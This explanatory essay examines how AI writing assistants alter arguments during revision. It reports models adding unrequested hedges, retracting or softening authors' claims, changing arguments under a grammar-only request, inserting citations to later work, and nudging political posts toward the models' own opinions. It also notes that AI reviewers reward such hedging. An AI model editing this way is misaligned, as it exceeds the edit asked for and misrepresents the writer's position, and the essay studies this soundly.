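The evidence on how a request's wording affects the depth of an edit is much better, though it comes from computer science papers. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, started from a complaint that recent GPT models narrow or withdraw authors' claims when asked to prepare a paper for review. They took 77 paragraphs from 20 peer-reviewed papers that all first appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so no chat assistant had edited them. Some paragraphs compared the work with earlier research or listed its contributions, and others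 analysed results or discussed what they meant.

Twelve models each rewrote every paragraph. Eight were GPT versions, from GPT-4o to GPT-6-astra, and the others were two Claude models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. Each prompt contained one paragraph, a phrase giving its location in the paper, and a request that included the words "Revise it so that it holds up under peer review."

Liao and colleagues measured the changes in two ways. For the first, another model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) read each rewrite sentence by sentence against the original and looked for *ungrounded qualifications*, which restrict or question a claim without any support in the material the writer had. A sentence counted if it did one of these things:

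- said what the results don't show, as in "these gains do not by themselves establish that…"
- raised a limitation or an alternative explanation that wasn't in the source
- confined a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them

The score is the number of ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, excluding limitations that the authors had stated themselves. To check the counting, Liao and colleagues planted sentences of known types in the authors' paragraphs. The coder caught 97% of the ungrounded qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the ordinary claims and genuine limitations.

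The second measure tracked the authors' 482 claims. A claim was *softened* if the rewrite stated it more tentatively or limited it to the settings tested. It was *retracted* if the rewrite said it didn't hold, hadn't been shown, or held only in a narrower form.

The authors' own paragraphs contained 0.04 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words. GPT-4o added almost none, GPT-5.5 had a rate of 0.29, and GPT-6-astra had a rate of 0.94, or roughly one per average-length paragraph. GPT-6-astra also retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims and softened another 38%. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same words, retracted 0.4% and softened 12%, and its rate of ungrounded qualifications was 0.05, about the same as the authors'.

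One of the papers describes ALTI, a method for tracing which parts of an input a language model relied on. The original explanation was that the methods did better on some datasets because those datasets are simpler, which makes the important words easier to find. GPT-6-astra wrote instead that the comparisons "do not establish that shorter inputs are inherently easier to interpret". GPT-5.5 only added that the results held "across the evaluated configurations".

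Liao and colleagues then tried nine wordings of the request, all of which forbade new results, numbers and citations. This table gives the share of claims that two of the models softened and retracted. The study doesn't give Claude's shares for the last two wordings.

| Request | GPT-6-astra softened | GPT-6-astra retracted | Claude Opus 5.5 softened | Claude Opus 5.5 retracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
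| Polish it | 9% | 0.2% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Polish it (internal report) | 7% | 0.2% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Polish it (top conference) | 11% | 0.0% | 7% | 0.2% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% | 15% | 0.2% |
| Address a reviewer's likely concerns | 33% | 9.5% | 15% | 1.1% |
| Maximise the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Make it hold up (harsh reviewers) | 33% | 5.8% | 14% | 0.6% |
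| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% | – | – |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% | – | – |

Under all three requests to polish, the rate of ungrounded qualifications stayed at the level of the originals, even for GPT-6-astra and even when the paragraph was going to a top conference. So the verb in the request does affect how the models edit, and a writer who wants their claims left alone can apparently prevent most changes to them by asking for polishing. But the coder still marked up to 11% of claims as softened, and Claude Haiku reversed a student's comparison when asked only about grammar.

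The requests to revise ask for roughly the same thing but get different results. "Maximise the chance of acceptance" raises the stakes as much as any of them, yet GPT-6-astra retracted less than 1% of claims under it. Asking the model to address a reviewer's concerns had the strongest effect, so the prospect of criticism seems to matter more than the prospect of failure. Any request to check the claims seems to prompt retractions, even if it doesn't mention a reviewer. When asked to "make it scientifically accurate", GPT-6-astra retracted about as many claims as it did for peer review. Nobody has tested whether letters work like papers, but if they do, the resident might get a more timid letter by asking for one that "stands up to the council" than by asking for one that "persuades the council".

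The models also interpreted the same request differently. "Make it hold up" can mean "defend my claims" or "remove the ones I can't defend", and GPT-6-astra treated it as the second far more often than Claude did. The two models differed more on that request than most of the requests differed from each other, so a writer can't predict from their wording alone how deep an edit will be.

Criticism from an earlier turn had an even larger effect. In another experiment, each model reviewed the paragraph as a peer reviewer would, then revised it to answer the review. After one round, GPT-5.5 had retracted 10.8% of the original claims and GPT-6-astra 25.3%, against 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. One paper said its network "has better stability properties", and the revision said "we therefore do not claim" this. By the third round, the paragraphs had grown to two or three times their original length.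 In the later rounds, Claude also added material that wasn't in the original, including citations to work published after the paper. Some retreat is to be expected, because the models had to answer the criticism and couldn't run new experiments. But many people do ask an assistant what is wrong with a draft and then tell it to fix the problems. When GPT-6-astra and Claude Opus 5.5 only polished a paragraph three times, they added almost nothing.

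### Whether the retreat was justified

A model may be right to withdraw a claim. To check this, Liao and colleagues had two PhD students compare GPT-6-astra's rewrites with the full papers, using the rewrites that answered a reviewer's likely concerns. The students judged 58 claims without knowing which model or request had produced each rewrite. The 7.9% comes from a different set of rewrites, so these results don't directly measure how many of those retractions were sound.

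The two students agreed that 18 of the changes were retractions. Eight of these withdrew claims that the paper's results contradicted or supported only in a weaker form, and eight withdrew explanations that the results neither confirmed nor refuted. None withdrew a claim that both students thought the paper supported. They agreed that 13 of the 18 were warranted and that one was unnecessary. The ALTI retraction was one of the 13, because the paper never separates input length from other features of the datasets.

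The added qualifications did much worse. The students looked at 60 from three models and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. A redundant qualification was true but told a careful reader nothing new, often because the authors had already limited the claim. In the library letter, it might be "one resident's difficulty with two buses does not establish that others would face the same difficulty", even though the resident never said it did.

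So the most drastic changes were mostly sound, and most of the small, cautious ones weren't worth making. This suggests an assistant shouldn't always leave a writer's claims alone, since an author about to submit an overstated claim would be better off hearing about it. But GPT-6-astra saw only one paragraph and couldn't know which claims the rest of the paper supported. In a paper on plain-language summaries of research, it wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification" in summaries from the journal *eLife*, although the paper's readability scores showed that those summaries do simplify more. It had made much the same change to the ALTI paragraph, where it happened to be right.

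Flagging the claim as doubtful would have worked in both cases, but the request was for the revised paragraph and nothing else, so a model could only keep the claim or change it. In an ordinary chat, it can flag the claim in a note, as OpenAI recommends for the bug in the code, and the author can check the paper. We therefore may not learn much from the study about what GPT-6-astra would do when it is free to comment.

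The exact rates are also uncertain. Of the 58 claims, the tracking model marked 46 as retracted, while both students saw a retraction in only 18 and at least one did in 28. Other tracking models also differed in what they counted as a retraction rather than a weakening, although GPT-6-astra retracted the most by every model's count. Each model wrote only one version of each paragraph. The newer GPT versions also ran at a high reasoning setting, which may account for some of the rise from version to version.

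### Reviewers and readers

Whether defensive writing helps the author depends on who reads it. Liao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash review the polished paragraphs and the ones revised with a reviewer's concerns in mind. Both rated the revised paragraphs higher for all four models that had done the rewriting. GPT-6-astra's revised paragraphs scored 1.22 points out of 10 higher overall than its polished ones, and 1.84 higher for soundness. Reviews of its revised paragraphs more often said they were too cautious, but even those reviews gave higher scores on average than the reviews of its polished paragraphs.

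Those paragraphs differed in other ways too, so Liao and colleagues had Grok delete only the ungrounded qualifications from 144 of the revised paragraphs. The overall score fell by 0.82 points on average. It fell most where Grok had removed the most words, which suggests some of the loss came from missing content. But it still fell by 0.41 in the third of the paragraphs that lost the fewest words. The AI reviewers seem to give higher scores for the qualifications themselves, including the kind the PhD students had mostly called redundant.

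Four senior PhD students in computer science read 20 paragraphs by GPT-6-astra without knowing where they came from. Half had been polished and half revised to address a reviewer's concerns. The AI reviewers had rated this kind of revision as clearer, but the students found the revised paragraphs harder to read (5.05 out of 7 for ease, against 5.75 for the polished ones) and more effort to understand. They also thought the authors sounded less sure of their main claim (3.38 out of 5, against 4.35). They answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so either the extra caution didn't stop them understanding the text or the questions were too easy to show that it did.

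The study used only four readers and two AI reviewers, so its results may not hold for readers in general or for conference reviewing. Liao and colleagues also didn't have the AI reviewers score the authors' original paragraphs, so it's unknown whether the defensive versions would outscore those too. They advise against using AI review scores to choose or train revisions unless someone also checks the qualifications against the evidence, because a model trained on such scores could learn to hedge. The resident has a simpler reason to care about hedging, since the councillors who receive the letter will notice if the writer sounds unsure that the library should stay open.

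## What cutting, reordering and joining do to an argument

Hedging is only one way an assistant can change an argument while appearing to tidy it. A written argument has a structure, made up of which claims support others, the order they come in and how much emphasis each gets. An assistant can correct every sentence in a draft without necessarily affecting this structure, but it can also produce a different argument by changing the structure and leaving the wording of the sentences alone.

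In the library note, the two bus journeys support the claim that the mother couldn't have got to the central library. That claim supports a conclusion the resident never states, presumably that the branch should stay open. The admission that 212 people isn't a lot doesn't support anything, but it stops the council from using the figure as a reply.

### Changes that are easy to miss

Writers easily miss a cut because the removed text is no longer on the page for them to object to. The obvious things to cut are statements that don't help prove the conclusion, and some software applies this rule strictly. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) describes a system that rewrites arguments as lists of premises with a conclusion. In 32.2% of its reconstructions, at least one premise played no part in proving the conclusion, so the system translates each argument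 into formal logic and removes any premise that no valid proof uses. This is sensible for a proof, but it would remove the resident's admission about the figure from the library letter.

Reordering an argument can reverse the conclusion readers draw from it. "The branch is small, but people depend on it" makes the same two claims as "people depend on the branch, but it is small", but most readers would take the first as a case for keeping the branch and the second as a case for closing it. The effect is less obvious in a longer text, but the reason that comes first tends to look like the main one. In the note, "212 is still 212 people" follows the admission and reads as a fallback. If it opened the letter, it would look like the resident's best point.

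A claim that merges two points often takes the wider scope. The note mentions 212 users and one woman who couldn't have managed two buses. "The branch's 212 users couldn't manage two buses" combines these points but is probably false. Merging can also make one reason depend on another. The mother couldn't have reached the central library, and at Marsh Lane Jean knew her name. These are separate reasons for keeping the branch, so the council could answer one without answering the other. If an assistant writes that the mother relied on Jean's company because the central library was too far away, a new direct bus would seem to answer both.

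Connectives such as "because" and "therefore" signal that one claim supports or explains another. In *A New Approach to Charity*, the philosopher Trudy Govier imagines a letter to an editor that calls Calgary an unfriendly city because the people at its zoo were unfriendly to the writer. Govier thinks it is fair to read this as a hasty argument, partly because the writer used the word "because". Without it, the letter might have been just two complaints. An assistant that adds a "because" to make a paragraph flow may therefore give the writer a bad inference to defend. In the library note, "so" would be the most dangerous connective, since "The site is right next to the new flats, so they want to shut it" makes an accusation where the writer only hinted at one.

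The effect of a hedge depends on the claim. "The central library is probably two buses away" would be odd but harmless. "The council arguably owes these people a library" concedes most of the argument, because a council with no money can easily decline to meet an obligation that is only arguable.

### Premises the writer left out

An assistant can also add a claim, by supplying a missing premise or naming a thesis. Philosophers have argued for decades about when this is legitimate, because they do it themselves when they set out other people's arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, the two main tasks of informal logic, the study of arguments in everyday language, are extracting arguments from what people say or write and assessing them. Gough and Tindale (1985) point out in *'Hidden' or 'Missing' Premises* that extraction has to come first, because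 nobody can judge an argument before deciding what is in it.

The usual view, which Hitchcock describes in *The problem of missing premisses*, is that when a conclusion doesn't follow from the stated premises, there is an unstated one that fills the gap. A common explanation is that people leave out what everybody knows. Govier's objection, in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, is that any gap has an indefinite number of possible fillers. Suppose the resident's reason is that the mother couldn't have managed two buses, and the conclusion is that the council should keep the branch open. Any of these premises would connect them:

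- If the mother couldn't have managed two buses, the council should keep the branch open.
- A council should keep open any service that somebody depends on.
- A council should keep a service open if the people who depend on it can't reach another.

A premise like the one at the top of the list can always be added, but it only repeats that the reason supports the conclusion. Govier uses a dialogue by Lewis Carroll to show why adding it is pointless. A tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't draw the conclusion until Achilles writes down, as a further premise, that the conclusion follows from them. The tortoise then wants another premise saying that the conclusion follows from the longer list, and so on without end. At some point a reader has to draw the conclusion without a premise saying that it follows, so a gap in an argument isn't always an omission.

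The premise about "any service" adds something new, but it is too broad. It would commit the resident to keeping every little-used service open, right after the resident has admitted that there is no money. Govier notes that such premises are useful to a critic because they are general, but that this also makes it doubtful that they capture what the person meant.

The premise about reaching another service fits the note better, since the resident mentions the buses. But "its not a shop" suggests a different premise, that public services exist for people no business would bother to serve. An assistant could write a good letter from either premise, but the letters would have different weaknesses. A council minibus to the central library would resolve the complaint about access, but might not resolve the other. Gough and Tindale prefer to call such premises "hidden" rather than "missing" because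 analysts are then more likely to look for them in the text, which here contains clues to both.

Govier also reports a more radical suggestion from Dan Levi, who argued in 1995 that gaps appear only because analysts insist on rewriting arguments as premises and conclusions. Levi argued that the problem would disappear if they kept the context and the speaker's voice. Few philosophers seem to have taken this up, but it fits the library note quite well. A reader who has pictured the mother doing the crossword by the radiator may not need a general principle about public services. If an assistant cuts that description to make room for the principle, it creates the gap that the principle fills.

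Unstated conclusions cause less trouble than unstated premises, because people are committed to whatever follows from their claims but not to every claim that would support them. In Govier's example, an advertisement claims that bigger burgers are better and that Burger King's are bigger. An analyst can safely add that Burger King's burgers are better, because this follows from what the advertiser said.

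This helps with naming a thesis. The tidy letter's claim of a "false economy" would support the resident's case but doesn't follow from it. "The council should keep the branch open" is a much safer thesis, though even this may go slightly too far. If the council owes something to a few people, it could perhaps meet that obligation with a mobile library, and the resident did ask where those people would go.

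### Charity

When a text allows several readings, analysts use the *principle of charity* and prefer a reading that makes the argument stronger. This keeps critics from wasting time on slips of the tongue. Many textbooks follow Michael Scriven's version, in which the analyst should take an argument to mean "something that a sensible person would have been likely to mean".

In *A New Approach to Charity*, Govier distinguishes three strengths of the principle of charity. Truistic charity requires only careful reading, with attention to context and irony. Moderate charity requires choosing the most plausible reading when the wording and context favour several equally. Strong charity requires looking for the most reasonable argument the passage could be made to express, even when what the person wrote is evidence against that reading.

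Govier tests them on a newspaper column about the Soviet boycott of the 1984 Olympics. The columnist, William Gold, wrote that nuclear weapons "will not disappear" and that "every" totalitarian regime seeks dominion over its neighbours. A reader applying strong charity would change "every" to "most" and have Gold say only that the weapons will not disappear in "the foreseeable future", which would make both claims easier to defend. But Gold had introduced the claim about the weapons as one of two things that were "certain", so Govier thinks an honest reading has to keep it as bold as he made it, even though this leaves the argument flawed. Govier adds that the fair response to an unclear writer is to point out the unclarity tactfully.

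Many writers on charity also tell analysts to be accurate, but Govier finds little advice on what to do when charity and accuracy conflict. Instructions to language models can have the same problem. *ReviewScore* (2025), which uses models to detect misinformed peer reviews, includes a prompt for checking whether a reconstruction is faithful to the original argument. The prompt's "Accuracy & Charity" criterion requires both the author's intended meaning and the strongest sensible reading of ambiguous passages, but it doesn't cover cases where the author meant something weaker.

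Govier mainly worries that strong charity makes other people seem to agree with us. Analysts judge what is sensible by their own standards, so the more sensible they make an argument, the closer it gets to what they already believe. Stevens says in *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation* that the argument then becomes a vehicle for the interpreter's own reasons. Every reading changes an argument a little, but for Stevens the change goes too far when the arguer would no longer recognise the argument as theirs. The damage can be hard to undo, because someone who complains about a generous reading looks ungrateful. Stevens also cites Lockard's work on how mainstream readers turn minority speakers' arguments into more familiar ones, which then displace the originals. In a council chamber, value for money is one such familiar argument.

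The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that readers have to be charitable, because we can't understand anyone without assuming that they are right about most things. Govier answers that this may be true of an unknown language, but that we usually understand all but one or two of a neighbour's words. Govier instead defends moderate charity, on the grounds that people who argue are normally trying to give good reasons.

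Stevens thinks that being less charitable isn't enough, because even a small change can lead away from what the person meant. Stevens cares instead about whose point of view makes the argument strong. *Egocentric* charity looks for a reading that seems strong to the interpreter, while *emic* charity looks for one that seems strong from where the arguer stands. Stevens recommends using both, usually starting with the arguer's view and then looking for a way to make the reason count for the interpreter as well. If the interpreter can't do this without distorting the reason, they have found an objection and should raise it.

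For the library note, an assistant would first work out why a few regular visitors matter so much to the resident. Then it would look for a way to make that reason persuasive to councillors who have a budget to balance. If it couldn't find one, it would tell the resident so instead of substituting a reason that councillors like better. This is sound advice, but the assistant has to know something about the person arguing. Asking would help, though Stevens warns that people can't always put their point more clearly, and that an interpreter has to notice a second reading before asking about it.

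Reading one side charitably can also hurt the other. In *The Paradox of Charity*, Lewiński objects that analysts forget an argument usually involves two parties who disagree. As Stevens explains the paradox, the more generously an interpreter reads one party, the more the other's objection looks like a misunderstanding. The resident's note contains the council's argument as well as the resident's. If an assistant expands "only 212 people a week use it" into a careful case about scarce resources, it is fair to the council, but the resident's "its not a shop" may then look like a failure to follow that case.

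These philosophers mostly have critics and opponents in mind. An assistant, unlike them, has no reason to make the resident's argument look weak, so the usual purpose of charity hardly applies. But its mistakes do more harm, because an assistant that reads too much into a letter replaces the text, which a critic would leave unchanged.

Much of the disagreement comes from two different aims. In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, Govier separates finding the best case for a conclusion from understanding how a particular person reasoned. Someone who only wants the best case can use any premise that helps, and doesn't particularly need to read the person's own reasons. Govier also warns that a clear reconstruction is easily mistaken for an accurate one. A debating team preparing for a motion on libraries would want the best case, but the resident asked for help with "this", which suggests the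 resident wanted help with their own argument.

### How emphasis changes a reader's judgement

Even when an assistant adds nothing, its choice of what to emphasize can affect what readers conclude. Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993) tried to bring together findings on this from several disciplines. Entman writes that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", so as to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it. Writers make a point more salient by placing it prominently, repeating it or linking it to a familiar symbol. Entman thinks what they leave out can matter just as much.

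Cutting the line about the flats, for example, removes an indiscretion, but it also removes the note's only rival explanation for the closure. Without that line, the letter doesn't challenge the council's explanation that there is no money.

Entman's best-known evidence comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and otherwise saved nobody. With this wording, 72% chose the certain option. Only 22% chose the same option when Kahneman and Tversky described it as one in which 400 people would die. Entman also cites a study by Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock on attitudes to AIDS. Most people supported the rights of people with AIDS when the survey presented the subject as a civil rights issue, and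 most supported mandatory testing when it presented the subject as a public health issue.

According to the AURA Lab, critics complain that researchers have defined framing in so many ways that the term can cover everything and explain little. It covers both of these studies, for example, even though Kahneman and Tversky described the same outcomes in different words, while the AIDS survey brought different values to mind. The survey is much closer to the library case, where one version reminds councillors of a duty and another reminds them of a budget.

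Councillors may not respond as strongly as people answering a survey. Entman says that frames affect many readers but not all, and that they work partly because most people know little about most public issues, whereas councillors know their own budget. But he also says that even an inconspicuous phrase can stand out if it fits how readers already think, and councillors who often work on budgets may need little prompting to think about costs.

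An argument can lose a frame even when the sentence that expressed it stays in the text. Entman criticises journalists for this, because a report can include scattered facts that contradict its dominant frame and still leave most readers with that frame. Similarly, an assistant could keep "it's not a shop" in the fourth paragraph of a letter about value for money, and few councillors would notice it.

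### Two arrangements of the library note

The two versions below use the resident's own words, apart from corrected punctuation and one or two changed pronouns. The first begins with the visitor figure.

> The council says only 212 people a week use the library on Marsh Lane. They want to shut it in April. And I know there's no money, I've seen the budget. But 212 is still 212 people. Where do they go? The central one is two buses. My mum couldn't have done that.

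The other leads with what the council owes.

> They want to shut the library on Marsh Lane in April. But it's not a shop, is it? Just because it's only a few people doesn't mean you don't owe it to them. My mum went every Tuesday after Dad died. She didn't even borrow much, she just sat by the radiator and did the crossword, and Jean on the desk knew her name. The council says only 212 people a week use it, and I'm not going to pretend that's a lot. And I know there's no money, I've seen the budget. Where do they go? The central one is two buses. Mum couldn't have done that.

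| Claim in the note | Figure first | Duty first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 212 people a week isn't a lot | Dropped | Kept, as an admission |
| There is no money | Kept, and answered with the figure | Kept, as an admission |
| A library isn't a shop | Dropped | Kept, with more emphasis |
| The council can owe a service to a few people | Dropped | Kept, and now the main point |
| 212 is still 212 people | Kept, and now the main point | Dropped |
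| The central library is two buses away, too far for the mother | Kept | Kept |
| The mother's Tuesdays, the radiator and Jean | Dropped | Kept, as an example of the duty |
| The site is suspiciously close to the new flats | Dropped | Dropped |
| *Not in the note* | Adds the suggestion that 212 users are enough to justify the cost | Adds a ranking, with the duty above the other reasons |

The version that leads with the figure uses only the resident's sentences but makes a different argument, and much of the change comes from one "But". In the note, it introduces "its not a shop", which answers the budget by denying that a library has to pay its way. Here it introduces the visitor figure, so the letter now answers the budget with a number. A councillor will ask whether 212 people are enough to justify the cost, and the letter depends on the answer being yes. As in the value-for-money letter,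 the case now rests on efficiency instead of obligation, and the resident had already more or less conceded that they couldn't win on efficiency.

The letter's argument now depends on the premise that 212 is enough, which nobody wrote down. The assistant made that premise necessary by putting the figure next to the budget and cutting the sentence about what the council owes. A program that checked each sentence of the letter against the note would detect no error, and the resident might not notice one either.

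The version that leads with the duty is closer to the note, but it still changes the argument. The resident began with the mother and reached the duty halfway through, perhaps while working out what to say. Putting the duty first makes the mother an example of a principle, when the resident may have introduced the principle to try to explain why she mattered. This version is probably the better letter, but the AI should tell the resident that it moved the duty to the top.

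### Telling arrangement from authorship

The most reliable way to tell whether an AI has arranged an argument or written one is to look at what each version depends on. Comparing the wording doesn't work, since the version that leads with the figure has almost no new words. Asking whether the writer recognises the argument is better, but Röttger and colleagues found that people readily accept AI-written opinions in place of their own.

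If refuting each important claim would damage the new version about as much as the draft, the assistant has only arranged the argument. The assistant has become one of its authors if refuting one of those claims would defeat the new version but not the draft, or if the new version needs a claim that the writer never made and that doesn't follow from what they wrote.

Suppose the council recounts and finds that only 90 people a week use the branch. The argument in the resident's note still holds, and so does the version that leads with the duty. The version that leads with the figure loses its main reason, so it fails the test even though it adds no new claims. The value-for-money letter fails for the same reason, and also because it depends on the savings being modest.

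The test also works for smaller changes. Correcting "its" changes nothing the argument depends on. Adding "so" before the mention of the closure makes the letter depend on a link between the council and the flats. Cutting the mention of the flats also changes the argument, though it helps the resident, because the council can no longer discredit the resident by disproving the hint.

The test requires knowing what the draft depended on, and sometimes nobody can say. Cacean (2024), in *Content Analysis of Argumentation Structures*, argues from theory and worked examples that an argument's structure can often be read in several ways, and that no rules for analysts can remove this freedom. Two careful readers could disagree about whether the resident's case rests on the duty to a few people or on the difficulty of getting to the central library, and an assistant that picks one reading decides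 a question the note left open.

The resident can settle it quickly if the assistant puts the test to them directly. It could ask, "If only 90 people used the branch, would you still want the council to keep it? What if the council ran a minibus to the central library?" Someone who says yes to both is arguing from duty, and probably cares more about Jean and the radiator than about the books.

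## How AI revision changes the position a text takes

The rewritten library letters are invented, so they show how a revision can change an argument but not how often language models do it, or in which direction. Several studies from 2026 tried to measure this. In one, people who relied on AI wrote more neutral essays. In another, models turned moderate opinions into extreme ones. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the researchers asked the models to do.

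### Essays about money and happiness

Abdulhai and colleagues paid 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay answering the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and gave the other 55 a chat window with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to use however they liked. In a pilot with eight people, some had barely used the model and others had let it do most of the writing, so the researchers divided the 55 into light and heavy users. The 28 light users said the model had produced less than 40% of their text, and their chat logs were consistent with this. The other 27 were classed as heavy users.

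A larger model, GPT-4o, then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among heavy users than in the control group. Heavy users' essays also relied more on statistics and expert opinion, while people writing alone drew more on personal experience. The tidy version of the library note similarly replaced the mother with a visitor count.

Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group rated theirs, but they were about as satisfied. They also reported struggling about as much with the writing, even though they had handed much of it over to the AI. Participants weren't asked to rate whether the essay expressed their opinion, though they could comment on this in their own words.

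The experiment can't show that heavy use made the essays neutral, because participants chose how much to use the model. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness has less to say and may be more inclined to let a model write the essay, but might have written a neutral essay without it too. Comparing everyone who had the model with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem, but the 68.9% figure excludes light users. The researchers also didn't ask participants for their views before they wrote, so nobody can check whether an essay matches what its writer thought.

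Still, the model probably contributed. When someone asks a chat assistant an open question without giving an opinion, the assistant often covers both sides, and a person who pastes in the answer gets a neutral essay. The light users' essays resembled the control group's, which one would expect if the model only changes the position of text that it writes, but also if people with firm views write their own essays.

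### Revisions of finished essays

In their study of the 86 student essays about self-driving cars, Abdulhai and colleagues did the prompting themselves, so the writers' choices couldn't affect the result. Each student had written a draft, received an expert's comments and revised it without AI. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to gpt-5-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. In five separate prompts, they asked for a general revision, "minimal" edits, grammar corrections, an expanded essay, and a complete essay continued from the first paragraph.

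The study compared the drafts and revisions using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. The distance between the embeddings of a draft and its revision shows roughly how far the text has moved. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. The models' revisions moved the essays much further, mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained none of the students' essays. Of the three models, gpt-5-mini moved the essays furthest and Claude Haiku moved them least.

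A large distance doesn't prove that an essay now argues for something else, because embeddings respond to style as well as meaning. If a model rewrites every essay in the same formal style, the embeddings will all move in the same direction even if every conclusion stays the same. The models certainly changed the wording. On a separate measure of vocabulary change, students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and gpt-5-mini's scored nearly three times as high. The researchers say that the models frequently changed conclusions and that the revised essays tended to favour self-driving cars, but they support this with examples instead of a count.

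Some of the edits are hard to explain as changes in style. The student whose "perhaps" Claude Haiku removed was doubtful about the whole idea of self-driving cars. In the model's version, America isn't ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages", which treats the advantages as given and leaves only the timing in question. The model also added a remark about production costs, which the student's passage didn't mention.

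Claude Haiku was asked to revise for grammar, but its other changes may well have been a response to the expert's comments rather than a failure to follow instructions. The models normally received these comments along with the instruction, and many of them were about claims, evidence and reasoning. When the researchers left the comments out, grammar corrections hardly moved the essays. On one embedding, the shift was 0.012 for Gemini and 0.013 for gpt-5-mini, and adding the comments roughly tripled both.

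The full instruction for "minimal" edits was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which doesn't tell the model to change as little as possible. A human editor given that request would probably change a lot too. On a second embedding, and without the expert's comments, gpt-5-mini moved the essays by 0.051 when asked for grammar edits and by 0.240 under the "minimal" instruction. For Gemini, the figures were 0.039 and 0.347.

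The study is good evidence about what happens when someone asks a model to rewrite an essay, especially when the request includes criticism. It is much weaker evidence that models can't correct grammar without changing the argument. All three models were small, cheap versions, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Stronger models won't necessarily revise more faithfully, since GPT-6-astra retracted far more of the computer scientists' claims than older GPT models did.

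### Posts about contested topics

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied changes of position more directly by scoring the opinion in each text before and after the edit. The texts covered 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and school uniforms. They asked nine models either to improve posts people had written on Twitter or to draft new posts from one-sentence arguments. In both cases, they told the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning.

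Each text received a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). For each topic, five classifiers compared the text's embedding with the average embeddings of human texts labelled "in favor" and "against", and the score was a weighted average of their results. The bias of an edit is the edited text's score minus the original's. For example, an edit that moves a post from 0.60 to 0.68 has a bias of 0.08 in favour. The main analysis leaves out edits that switched a text to the other side, because a user would be unlikely to post the result, but the results were similar with those edits included.

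Google's Gemma 3 12B made the Twitter posts more favourable to every topic except atheism. Most of the other models showed similar patterns, though the bias was too small to distinguish from zero for a few combinations of model and topic.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked the models for their own statements on each topic and scored those in the same way. The correlation between a model's stated opinion and the bias of its edits was .41. Models therefore tend to push posts towards the opinions they express, but those opinions account for only about a sixth of the variation in bias. The models expressed favourable opinions of atheism, for example, but tended to edit posts against it. A developer who tests only a chatbot's stated political opinions could therefore miss bias in how it edits other people's political posts.

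Gemma moved posts about both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in their favour. A tendency to make posts friendlier might explain this, whereas a political leaning wouldn't. Posts against a politician often contain insults, and a model that tries to improve one may tone it down. The classifiers could then mistake the milder tone for more support. To check that their scores respond to ideology, Tsirtsis and colleagues gave the models various political viewpoints before the task. The bias in favour of abortion weakened as the viewpoint became more conservative, and eventually reversed. This shows that specifying a viewpoint can change the bias, but not that a political leaning explains the bias when no viewpoint is specified.

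Separate evidence suggests that polishing removes hostility. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, asked four small open models to polish people's messages while keeping the meaning. They trained another model to rate messages and compared its ratings of the original and polished versions with ratings by human readers. After Llama 3.1 8B polished the messages, the rating model's hostility ratings tracked the human ones only 42% as well as before. The rating model could still tell positive messages from negative ones about as well as before.

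In one case, a writer complained that "some drunk moron will start another one soon", and Llama changed this to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". The new sentence is politer but no longer blames anybody. The resident's remark, "funny how the site is right next to the new flats", could easily lose its point in the same way if an assistant wrote that the library "is located near a new residential development".

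### When everyone uses the same editor

A shift of a few hundredths in one post hardly matters. Tsirtsis and colleagues wanted to know what happens when many people use the same AI model and read each other's posts, so they adapted Friedkin and Johnsen's mathematical model of how opinions spread. Each person starts with an opinion between 0 and 1, and at every step forms a new one by taking a weighted average of their starting opinion and the opinions they see others express. The weight on their starting opinion, λ, represents their stubbornness.

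The researchers then put an AI editor between the writer and the readers. When someone's opinion is *x*, other people see

*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*v*

Here *v* is the opinion that the editor pulls every text towards, and *m* is how much of the writer's opinion remains after the edit. If *m* is 1, the editor doesn't change the writer's opinion.

The effect is easiest to see when everyone is identical. Suppose everyone starts at 0.4, slightly against some proposal, with a stubbornness of 0.3, which is the weight they give their starting opinion. The AI editor gives each opinion a weight of 0.9 and its target of 0.8 a weight of 0.1, so an edited post expresses 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44. Readers average that with their starting opinion and arrive at 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.44 = 0.428. Their next posts start from 0.428, and the editor moves those up as well.

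| Step | Opinion people hold | Opinion their edited posts express |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.400 | 0.440 |
| 1 | 0.428 | 0.465 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.481 |
| 3 | 0.457 | 0.491 |
| Settled | 0.476 | 0.508 |

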